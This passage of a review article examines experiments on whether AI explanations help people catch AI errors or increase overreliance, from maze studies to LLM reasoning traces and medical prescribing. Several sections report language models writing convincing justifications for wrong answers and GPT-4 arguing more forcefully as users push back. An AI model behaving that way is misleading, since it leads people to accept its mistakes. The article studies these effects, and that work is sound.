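| Answer only vs. highlighted path, 50×50 | 1.74 | 5.7 (2.4 to 15.8) |
| Written vs. highlighted path, 25×25 | 1.63 | 5.1 (1.7 to 16.1) |
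| Written vs. highlighted path, 50×50 | 1.63 | 5.1 (2.0 to 13.1) |
| Answer only vs. highlighted path, 50×50, with bonuses | 2.47 | 11.8 (5.6 to 28.8) |
| $0.01 bonus vs. $0.50 bonus, 50×50 | 0.93 | 2.5 (1.5 to 4.3) |

Highlighted paths clearly helped in the largest mazes, and the effect appeared again in the bonus experiment with new participants. The evidence that they help *more* in harder mazes is weaker. Vasconcelos and colleagues count the result for the smallest mazes as confirming their prediction of no difference, but the interval includes effects ranging from cutting the odds of overreliance to about a ninth to raising them fivefold. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a difference of 1.6 on the log-odds scale between the effects in the largest and smallest mazes, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 3.7, so the effects could be equal.

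There was also little overreliance for explanations to reduce in the smallest mazes. Among people who saw only the AI's answer, the odds of accepting wrong advice were about 50 times lower in the 10×10 mazes than in the 25×25 ones, probably because most people could see the correct exit for themselves.

### What was unusual about the mazes

The explanation showed a valid path whenever the AI was right and a visibly flawed one whenever it was wrong, so anyone who noticed the path crossing a wall could be sure that the AI was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose these "perfect" explanations, which are more reliable than real ones, so that explanation quality wouldn't affect the results.

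The 0% result needs particular caution because it comes from only 15 people, who each saw three wrong answers. Even if 18% of people would accept at least one of the three, a group of 15 would include none of them about one time in 20. Also, a program that can turn a path blue after it crosses a wall has already detected the mistake, so it could withhold the answer. The result shows that people reject advice when they can see that it is wrong, but not how to make mistakes visible when no program can detect them.

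The researchers tried a more realistic task before the maze experiments. In two preregistered experiments, participants answered questions about Wikipedia text, which was one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard version. The explanation highlighted the answer in the text. The effects didn't appear to be large, so the researchers stopped both experiments well short of the planned number of participants and didn't report the figures. They think the hard version was too easy, because people could skim five paragraphs for key words. In one of the experiments, at least 7 of the 17 people who did the hard version without highlights described skimming or searching. This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers came up with it after seeing the results. The maze experiments therefore show that the predicted effect can occur, but the researchers chose that task because it suited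 the theory.

Few existing explanations are as easy to check as a highlighted maze path. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Vasconcelos says developers have few explanation methods that take substantially less work to check than the task itself, and adds, "Maybe we need to build some."

### Explanations as certificates

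Fok and Weld argue more broadly that an explanation leads to complementary performance only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer. For example, a judge who knows that an AI gave a lot of weight to a defendant's age still doesn't know whether the defendant will reoffend.

Fok and Weld compare a useful explanation to a certificate in computer science, which is a piece of evidence that makes a "yes" answer easy to verify. Some problems have solutions that can take extremely long to find but are quick to check. An example is deciding whether three colors are enough to color every point in a network so that no two linked points match. With all known methods, the time needed to find such a coloring can grow exponentially with the size of the network. But a finished coloring serves as a certificate, because anyone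 can verify it by looking at each link once. Problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that are quick to check make up the class called NP. A proof that a computer can check works the same way.

A highlighted path is a certificate for a maze because a person can check it by following it from start to finish, whereas finding a path may mean exploring many dead ends.

A valid path proves that an exit is reachable, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the exit is unreachable, because there may be another route. This made no difference in the maze experiments, because the simulated AI never gave an invalid path to the right exit. It would matter elsewhere. For example, a mathematician who finds a gap in a proof still doesn't know whether the theorem is true, and has to either reject an answer that may be right or do the work from scratch.

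Whether an explanation lets a person verify the AI's answer depends on the question. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where a person must decide which exit is nearest. The AI picks one and draws a path to it. The person can check that the path is valid, but not that the other exits are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation won't help, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit will. Even then, the person would have to trust that each path is the shortest to its exit.

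The same kind of explanation can also work for one task and fail for another. A reader can confirm where Albert Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, but can't tell from the highlighted praise in Fok and Weld's film review whether the review was positive.

Fok and Weld also conclude that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation truthfully describes how the AI reached its answer. A valid path through a maze is equally convincing whether the AI used it to find the exit or drew it afterward. A complete list of the numbers in a large statistical model would be truthful but almost useless for checking one prediction.

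An explanation can help a person verify an answer only if the person knows enough to recognize a correct solution and the available information settles the question. No explanation can let someone verify a prediction about whether a person will commit another crime, because the outcome depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. Psychologists found a similar pattern in human groups. A group could solve a mathematical problem if just one member had the right answer and could show the others that it was right.

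### The evidence for the verification theory

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. For each result, the table shows whether the explanation let people verify the answer and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

| | Did better together | Did better together, but also without explanations | Didn't do better together |
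|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation didn't allow verification | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The match is perfect, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves, with the theory in mind and the results available. They could have classified some of the experiments differently. In two of them, people answered multiple-choice questions about long texts with the help of written arguments. Fok and Weld classify the arguments as verifiable in the experiment that succeeded and as not verifiable in the one that failed. The arguments in the successful experiment were interactive, which may have made them easier to verify, but the interaction could also have helped in some other way. In a fairer test, people who don't know the results would rate how easy the explanations are to verify.

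Some of the pattern in the table may reflect the gap in ability between people and the AI, as well as the explanations. In several of the 21 failures, including Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was far more accurate than the participants, so they had little room to improve on it. In the maze experiments, people and the AI were about equally accurate.

### Two conditions for cheap checking

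If researchers call an explanation easy to check whenever it helps, no experiment can disprove the theory that explanations help when they are easy to check. Researchers need a definition of "easy to check" that doesn't depend on whether the explanation helped.

An explanation makes a recommendation easy to check if checking takes much less time and effort than doing the task, and if a person who checks a wrong recommendation is likely to notice the mistake. A highlighted maze path meets both conditions. A written path fails the first because following the words takes too much work. Highlighted praise in a film review fails the second because it is quick to read but doesn't reveal the mistake. The review article *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly distinguishes features that make an answer easier to verify from features that only make it look more authoritative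 or complete.

Researchers could measure both conditions before testing an explanation. They could time one group doing the task alone and another checking answers, and count how many errors the second group finds when it has to check every answer. The more realistic experiments since 2024 haven't measured the conditions separately, but several show what happens when an explanation saves time without exposing errors.

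### Faster checking that misses more errors

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that seems to make checking easier. A language model writes out its reasoning and highlights the facts it takes from the question. Each fact has the same color in the question and the answer, so readers can quickly see where it came from. The researchers asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right, with at most two minutes for each. Everyone saw the model's written reasoning, but only some saw the highlights.

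Highlights cut the average time per answer from 62 seconds to 47. People also recognized more of the right answers, 84% instead of 79%. But overreliance, the share of wrong answers they accepted, rose from 28% to 45%.

By the break-even rule, the highlights would improve overall accuracy only if the model were right more than about 75% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right more often than wrong. They estimate that highlights would still raise accuracy on typical sets of questions.

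The shorter times could mean that people checked the answers more efficiently or that they checked less. A highlight shows that a number in the answer also appears in the question, but not that the model used the number correctly. People may have taken the matching colors as a sign that someone had already checked the answer.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to real research work. An AI had extracted facts from three articles about conservation, such as where a study took place and what it found. Participants judged 15 of the AI's answers, about 30% of which were wrong. Of the 162 participants, a third could open the full article, a third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

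The last two rows of the table are calculated from the reported averages, on the assumption that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Matching paragraphs | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
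| Wrong answers accepted | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |

Written explanations and matching paragraphs both saved time, and the differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. But people with written explanations accepted far more wrong answers, while people with matching paragraphs caught errors at least as well as those with the full article. The paragraphs gave people evidence to judge for themselves, whereas the explanations gave them another opinion, which usually supported the answer because the researchers had instructed the language model to justify it.

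Some features of the experiment probably made the written explanations look worse than they would in practice. People who saw them couldn't open the article, so they couldn't check the answers independently. The instructions also told them that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. Separately, no group saw the answers without supporting material, so the experiment can't show whether written explanations are worse than no supporting material.

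In a further analysis, Irons and colleagues separated simple answers, such as a location, from answers that summarized or combined several points. All three groups were about equally accurate on the simple answers. On the more complex ones, people with the full article did best, although their lead over people with a few paragraphs could have been due to chance. A few paragraphs may leave out something a person needs to judge a summary.

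### Whether people look at the evidence

Evidence can help people catch an AI's errors only if they look at it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people evaluate an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict with a click, without leaving the page. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty, while others saw only the verdict and a confidence score.

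People in every group relied on the documents and rated them the most useful source. Those who saw a written explanation used the documents less, but turned to them when the explanation seemed weak or incomplete. In an earlier question-answering experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, the evidence was behind links to other websites, and people opened at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the cost-benefit account would predict this pattern.

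In a small pilot, some of Warren and colleagues' participants concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then added a five-minute limit per claim and, instead of asking whether the claim was true, asked participants whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. So the main experiment doesn't show how much people would use the evidence with unlimited time or a different question.

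### Hard work and hard judgment

The maze results suggest that explanations help most when a task is hard. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found the reverse. They asked 200 participants to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon, physician or professor. About half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI's answer.

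The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they classified the biographies without help. They selected 14 biographies on which the AI was wrong and most people in a preliminary test had disagreed with it. Participants who accepted the AI's answer on these had therefore probably been influenced by it.

Highlights reduced overreliance on the AI when the biographies were easy. The benefit disappeared as the biographies became harder, and for the hardest ones the highlights may have increased overreliance.

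Zhang and colleagues explain the contrast with the mazes by separating two kinds of difficulty. Anyone who puts in enough effort can find the exit of a large maze with certainty, but rereading a short, ambiguous biography won't settle whether the person is a surgeon or a physician. Highlighted words can help someone who already has a good idea of the answer notice that the AI is relying on the wrong clues, but they can't help much when the clues themselves are ambiguous.

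This fits Fok and Weld's theory better than it fits the cost-benefit account. Easy biographies take little effort to classify, so an explanation can't save people much work, yet these are the ones where the highlights helped. Participants also earned a bonus of only £0.01 for each right answer, which gave them little reason to check. Perhaps the highlights drew people's attention to mistakes they would otherwise have overlooked, even though they hadn't decided to check.

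### Stronger models may be harder to check

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested explanations in mathematics, which might seem an ideal subject for verification because each step of an argument is either valid or not. They asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition-level questions. The students were already good at this when they saw only the answer, judging 83.6% correctly, compared with 80.9% when they also saw the model's written reasoning. With about 150 judgments of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the reasoning helped.

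Zhu and colleagues then used AI models as judges to compare seven language models on mathematical and factual questions. The more accurate a model was, the less its explanations tended to help the judges tell its right answers from its wrong ones, mainly because the stronger models gave more convincing reasoning for their wrong answers. Training one smaller model on people's preferences also made its errors harder to detect. The researchers suspect that this training makes all of a model's answers more fluent, which removes clues that an answer is wrong. AI judges may not respond to explanations as people do, although their verdicts agreed moderately well with the students' in the first part of the study.

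Rewording the explanations or adding expressions of uncertainty didn't help the judges, but adding new information did. For mathematics, the researchers had a model compare several attempts at the same question and rewrite its explanation to show where the attempts differed. For factual questions, they added the results of an outside fact-check. In both cases, the judges became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

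## Experiments with explanations written by language models

In Bansal and colleagues' LSAT experiment, a researcher had to write every argument by hand. A language model can now write one in seconds, as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), researchers asked language models to explain incorrect answers. The explanations made the answers look right to both people and AI judges, often by reframing the question or mentioning only the details that supported the answer. The human raters disagreed with each other considerably, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

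A language model's explanation also may not describe how the model reached its answer. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that such text isn't really an explanation, because it doesn't accurately reflect the process that produced the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process. A model produces a reasoning trace before its answer, but according to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recent experiments found only a loose connection between the correctness of the trace and the correctness of the answer. Many users also don't see the full trace, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries.

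On Fok and Weld's view, whether an explanation faithfully records the model's work matters little if the text lets a person verify the answer. It matters more when the person can't, because a faithful trace would include any mistake in the work, while an explanation written afterward to support the answer can leave the mistake out.

### More acceptance of right and wrong answers

Si, Goyal and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, 2023) with GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They asked 80 crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, to judge 20 factual claims each. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, for example that Neptune has more than 13 moons and only one spacecraft has visited it. One group had no help. Another saw ten passages from Wikipedia. A third saw a short paragraph in which ChatGPT, using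 the same passages, gave a verdict on the claim and explained it. The verdicts were right 78% of the time.

| | No help | Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

People who read explanations took about one minute per claim, while those who read passages took two and a half. The explanation group scored 8 points higher than the passage group when ChatGPT was right and 19 points lower when it was wrong. By the break-even rule, explanations lead to higher overall scores than passages only if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. ChatGPT's accuracy was slightly above that level, so the two groups' overall scores were close.

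Participants who saw explanations accepted 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. Participants without AI help made the same mistakes 51% of the time, so the AI accounts for about 14 percentage points. The experiment can't show how much of that came from the explanations, because no group saw the verdicts without explanations.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. One participant said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, the more they could rely on it. The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. They prepared Theta's responses in advance using real AI products, so they could control what each response contained. Each response gave a right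 or wrong answer, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations.

Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. They also made people more confident in their own final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. This is good evidence that a language model's explanation can increase overreliance, because the experiment was fairly large and compared answers with explanations to the same kind of answers without them.

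If explanations work by persuasion, more persuasive ones should have a larger effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Half predicted incomes from the 1994 US census data that Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had used with groups of only nine people. The other half predicted whether students would pass a class. Everyone saw predictions from the language model GPT-4o, which was right in about 70% of cases. A quarter of participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw a short explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, which appeared word by word to encourage them to read it.

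Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and become less accurate, but the results supported neither prediction. Neutral explanations increased reliance most clearly (p = 0.03). Persuasive ones had a similar but less certain effect, and extremely persuasive ones had a smaller effect, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language off-putting. Accuracy didn't differ detectably between the four groups.

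In a further, unplanned analysis, the researchers found that acceptance of wrong predictions had risen at least as much as acceptance of right ones. This happened even though participants learned after each decision whether they had been correct. The explanations could hardly have helped anyone spot a mistake, since they mostly restated in sentences what a table on the same screen already showed, such as a student's study time and number of absences.

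Accuracy stayed flat, but an experiment of this size could easily miss a small gain. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, an equal five-point rise in acceptance of correct and wrong advice would raise accuracy by only two points. The results are therefore consistent with a general rise in acceptance, a larger rise on wrong predictions, or something in between.

### Exam problems that people couldn't solve

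Palod and colleagues wanted to study people who must rely on an explanation because they can't check the answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the JEE Advanced, a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had studied these subjects, so they could follow an explanation, but few could have solved the problems.

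The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that makes its full reasoning traces public. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people:

- The recommendation-only group saw the problem and R1's answer.
- The trace group also saw R1's full reasoning trace.
- The summary group saw a summary of the trace, written by another model.
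- The one-sided group saw a written rationale for the answer. A different DeepSeek model wrote it after R1 had answered, on instructions to explain why the answer was correct.
- The two-sided group saw reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

The table gives the published results, except for the differences column, which is the first column minus the second. The last column shows what Palod and colleagues call "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

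| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Accuracy | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| One-sided rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided rationale | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 60.4% | 40.9% |

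The acceptance of wrong answers is the most important column, and another of the paper's tables offers a way to check it. That table lists accuracy and recall, which is the share of right answers that people accepted. Since half of the answers were right, the earlier formula for team accuracy rearranges to

share of wrong answers accepted = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy.

For the recommendation-only group, this gives 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538, or about 53%. The same calculation gives 55% for reasoning traces, 52% for summaries, 58% for one-sided rationales and 47% for two-sided ones. These figures match the published ones to within about one percentage point.

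The paper's abstract describes reasoning traces and one-sided rationales as "persuasive but not informative", because they lead people to accept answers whether or not the answers are correct. The results don't support this description. Compared with the recommendation-only group, people who saw traces accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as the two-sided group did, and both groups had the same accuracy. One-sided rationales raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points and of right answers by 14. By the break-even rule, one-sided rationales would improve accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 22% of the time.

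In the introduction, Palod and colleagues go further, stating that traces and rationales significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation. But in their table, false trust was highest in the group without explanations. They suggest in a footnote that these participants knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones when they saw only the answer. That is plausible, but it implies that the explanations helped other participants tell them apart.

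False trust is also a poor measure of overreliance, because it depends on how many right answers people accept. It was about 5 points lower in the trace group than in the recommendation-only group, even though both groups accepted the same share of wrong answers.

All of these differences could be due to chance, although the 15-point gain from traces on right answers is borderline. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so two groups could easily differ by up to 14 points by chance, and by more if some people are generally more trusting than others. No explanation changed acceptance of wrong answers by more than about 7 points. The main text reports no significance tests. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether traces and rationales increase overreliance, reduce it or have no effect. People who couldn't verify the answers fairly clearly accepted roughly half of the wrong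 ones, whatever they saw.

The case for two-sided rationales is also weaker than the abstract suggests. Palod and colleagues describe them as the only type that helped people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but summaries of the traces did the same by smaller margins. In one example from the paper, R1 had correctly solved an integral, and the two-sided rationale's argument against the answer was a list of generic warnings, such as that someone might apply a symmetry rule wrongly. A reader who can't do the integral can't tell whether such a warning applies.

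Si and colleagues also tested two-sided explanations, in which ChatGPT argued both that a claim was true and that it was false. People who read these relied less on ChatGPT's wrong explanations but judged the claims no more accurately than people who read Wikipedia passages. The two-sided group saw no verdict from ChatGPT, so they had no recommendation to accept.

How much participants knew may have mattered more than the type of explanation. Palod and colleagues asked them before each problem whether they could solve it. On problems that people said they could answer immediately, the recommendation-only group, which saw only R1's answer, judged 80% correctly, more than any other group. On problems that people might have solved with more time, the two-sided group did best, at 64%, compared with 47% for the recommendation-only group. On problems that people said they couldn't solve, the trace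 group did best, at 59%, and the recommendation-only group again scored 47%. These subgroups are small, so the rankings may not hold in a larger experiment.

### What people notice in an explanation

After judging each answer, participants in the same experiment said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached that answer. They said yes for 83% of one-sided rationales but only 57% of reasoning traces. The rationales came from a different model, which had no access to R1's reasoning, so they couldn't have shown how R1 reached its answers. This fits Sarkar's concern that such text creates an illusion of understanding.

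Participants accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they didn't. The published figures imply that R1 was right in about 55% of the cases where they found the trace helpful and 44% of the others. A helpful-looking trace was therefore weak evidence that the answer was right, but people seem to have treated it as strong evidence. Some may also have called a trace helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

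Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in an AI's reasoning to find out which ones people notice. Each of 800 crowdworkers saw one scenario, presented as a picture with a short text, and the AI's verdict on whether the scenario was morally acceptable, with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning sometimes skipped an important step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail. Participants then said whether it contained an error.

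They reported an error in 69% of cases with a contradiction and 66% of cases with an invented detail, but only 39% of cases with a missing step. They also reported an error in 16% of cases where the reasoning was sound. Missing steps are hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. Missing steps also seem to be common. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the errors in reasoning from six models, including GPT-5.2 itself, omissions were by far the most frequent type. But some of the missing steps that people didn't report may simply have been too obvious to need stating.

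The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning. Participants reported errors in 50% of cases when it used hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", 47% when the tone was neutral, and 41% when it used phrases such as "without doubt". Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people less critical. However, people caught about 58% of the planted errors overall, so these lower averages appear to include reasoning that had no errors. A confident tone may therefore have made people report fewer errors, whether or not the errors were real. The drop was largest for missing steps, which suggests that people did overlook some real errors.

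People who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who read sound reasoning, while those who caught one agreed less. This could be because noticing an error made them doubt the verdict, or because people who already disagreed with the verdict looked harder for errors.

This experiment shows which flaws in reasoning people overlook when asked to look for them. It does not measure overreliance, because a flawed argument can support a correct verdict and many of the moral questions had no clear right answer. It also cannot show whether the reasoning made people more likely to accept a wrong verdict, because every group saw reasoning.

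Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' study happened to contradict themselves. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contained a contradiction than when it didn't or when there was no explanation. An explanation can therefore reduce overreliance if it contains a flaw that people can see. Three examples are too few to show how general this is, and the explanations may have differed in other ways. Contradictions may also become a less useful warning sign as models improve, since Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models gave more convincing reasoning for their wrong answers.

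A person who doubts an explanation from a language model can also question the model, which was impossible with most earlier AI explanations. Walsh, in an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a study of 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output while working on a business problem. GPT-4's arguments for its answers became more forceful as the consultants pushed back harder. Someone who checks an answer by asking the same model to justify it therefore risks getting a more persuasive argument for the same mistake, though newer models may respond differently.

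### When the evidence is within reach

In a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people could open the evidence with one click, and written explanations had no detectable effect on how often they used the AI's verdicts (p = 0.16).

| | Confidence score only | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the AI's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
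| Wrong verdicts used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| People who opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Warren and colleagues conclude that written explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people have access to the evidence. The results fit this, but they don't rule out a moderate effect. Each group made fewer than 300 judgments of wrong verdicts, all on the same four claims. The true effect of explaining a wrong verdict could be anything from a drop of about 4 points to a rise of about 12. The observed rises of 3 points on right verdicts and 4 on wrong ones are in the direction that Kim and colleagues found.

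The explanations more clearly affected how people used the evidence, since many who saw one settled for the explanation alone or one document. This didn't measurably harm their judgments of these eight claims, but it could do more harm where an explanation leaves out important information found only in the documents.

The option of doing more research probably also reduced overreliance, because people could turn down a doubtful verdict without deciding that it was wrong. In most of the other experiments, rejecting the AI's answer meant committing to a different one.

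In the experiment mentioned earlier, Kim and colleagues tested links to sources, a form of evidence that takes more effort to reach. The links increased acceptance of right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, even though people usually left the links unopened. Warren and colleagues suggest that links may have helped mainly because people recognized the sources as credible. That could explain the increase for right answers, but a credible-looking link should also make a wrong answer more convincing. The drop in acceptance of wrong answers more likely came from the minority who opened the links and found that the source contradicted the answer.

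The researchers had also made sure that the sources contained correct information. AI search products can't guarantee this. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation in which popular AI search engines often gave inaccurate citations and made claims their sources didn't support.

Adding an explanation to the evidence may not help much. In Si and colleagues' experiment, one group saw both the Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT's explanation, with references linking the two. This group relied less on wrong explanations than people who saw only the explanation, but was no more accurate than people who saw only the passages.

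### The "Persuasion Paradox" and its revision

In the abstract of a 2026 paper, Cohen, Feng and Bloch reported a "Persuasion Paradox", in which fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on an AI without reliably making them more accurate. They wrote that explanations of visual puzzles substantially reduced people's ability to recover from the AI's errors, and that people did significantly better when shown the AI's estimated probability for each possible answer. A later version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, omits the paradox and the other two claims.

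The claims rested on an experiment with 100 university students, in five groups of 20. Each student attempted ten puzzles, working out which picture completes a grid. The AI was right on six of them. Students without AI solved 25% of the puzzles, and the four groups with AI solved between 54% and 61%, with no significant differences among them. Almost all of the benefit seems to have come from seeing the AI's answer.

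The error recovery rate is the share of the AI's mistakes on which a student rejected the AI's answer and found the right one. It was 16% with written explanations and 38% with probabilities. The p-value for the difference across the four groups with AI support was 0.055, just above the usual threshold for significance of 0.05. With 20 people per group and four AI mistakes per person, the experiment was too small to settle whether explanations cause harm, and a p-value slightly below the threshold wouldn't have changed that.

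The two groups also saw answers from different AI systems, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, produced the written explanations and accompanying answers, while a specialized puzzle-solving network produced the probabilities and accompanying answers. The groups may therefore have faced different mistakes, some easier to spot than others.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes a third experiment, which had a very different result. Eighty students answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six. Some saw an explanation written by ChatGPT-5, and others saw one of the short arguments from Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

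| | Right answers accepted | AI's errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and human-written argument | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones. The people who saw these explanations were the only group to beat the AI's own 60% accuracy. The difference in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on error correction is less certain because the paper reports the same test statistic for it as for accuracy. Two different outcomes would almost never produce identical statistics, so one of the figures is probably a copying mistake.

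The researchers suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones, because a reader has to translate words about a picture back into shapes and positions. They acknowledge that the experiments also differed in the AI models, the quality of the explanations and how informative the probabilities were. On the LSAT questions, for instance, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the probabilities were little use as a warning of errors.

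Another possible reason, based on Fok and Weld's theory, is that an LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text and may notice where it goes wrong. This can't be the only reason, because the visual puzzles also contain all the information needed to solve them, and because the human-written arguments in Bansal and colleagues' experiment made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Those arguments were at most two sentences long, which may have left readers with too little to check. Even with ChatGPT-5's explanations, students left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

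## Experiments with medical trainees, professionals and real decisions

Most participants in the experiments described so far had little training in the task and little to lose by getting it wrong. Professionals might recognize a poor explanation because they know more, or check more carefully because their mistakes matter. Researchers have tested this with medical students, physicians, radiologists and people who screen competition entries. However, the medical experiments used written cases or images, so mistakes could not harm patients.

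### Medical students choosing drugs

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a teaching hospital in Wuhan, China. Each student answered 15 questions about which of five drugs to prescribe, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The advice came from the language model GPT-4o, which answered 73.4% of the question bank correctly. The students averaged 61.7% on a ten-question test beforehand.

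The students divided 100 points among five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right, saw the AI's advice, and then divided the points again. "Accuracy" here means the percentage of points a student placed on the right drug. Students earned more for placing their points well, and their answers also determined how much the researchers donated to patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease.

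Half of the students saw only the recommendation, and half also saw a written rationale. Rationales raised accuracy by 6.3 points when GPT-4o was right and lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when it was wrong (p < 0.01 for both). Because both groups saw the same kind of advice, this is good evidence that the rationales themselves made wrong advice more harmful.

Overall, though, the rationales raised accuracy by 3.3 points, because GPT-4o was right often enough for the gains to outweigh the losses. By the break-even rule, rationales would raise accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 44% of the time. The exact figures are somewhat unsettled, because another draft, *AI Transparency Paradox* by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports different effects for the same number of students and decisions. It gives a gain of 4.3 points when the AI is right and a loss of 4.6 when it is wrong, which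 would put the break-even point at about 52%.

Some students saw a single recommended drug, while others saw GPT-4o's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Rationales for wrong advice lowered performance by 6.6 points when students saw probabilities and by 3.1 points when they saw a single drug, although the researchers had expected the probabilities to make students more cautious. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the probabilities left students with some doubt, which the rationale then removed.

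### How much the students overrated the AI

Khanna and colleagues also estimated how accurate the students seemed to think the AI was. They calculated the accuracy a perfectly rational person would have to assume to move as many points as each student did.

Suppose the AI is right with probability μ and, when it is wrong, is equally likely to pick any of the other four drugs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of new evidence, then gives

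odds after the advice = odds before the advice × 4μ / (1 − μ).

The odds are the chance that the recommended drug is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. The researchers knew each student's odds before and after the advice, so they could solve for μ.

For example, a student might give a drug 30 points and then raise this to 85 after the AI recommends it. The odds rise from 0.43 to 5.67, or about 13-fold, which a rational person would do if the AI were right 77% of the time. (The paper uses the same example but puts the answer at about 85%. This appears to be a slip, because the paper's own formula gives 77%.)

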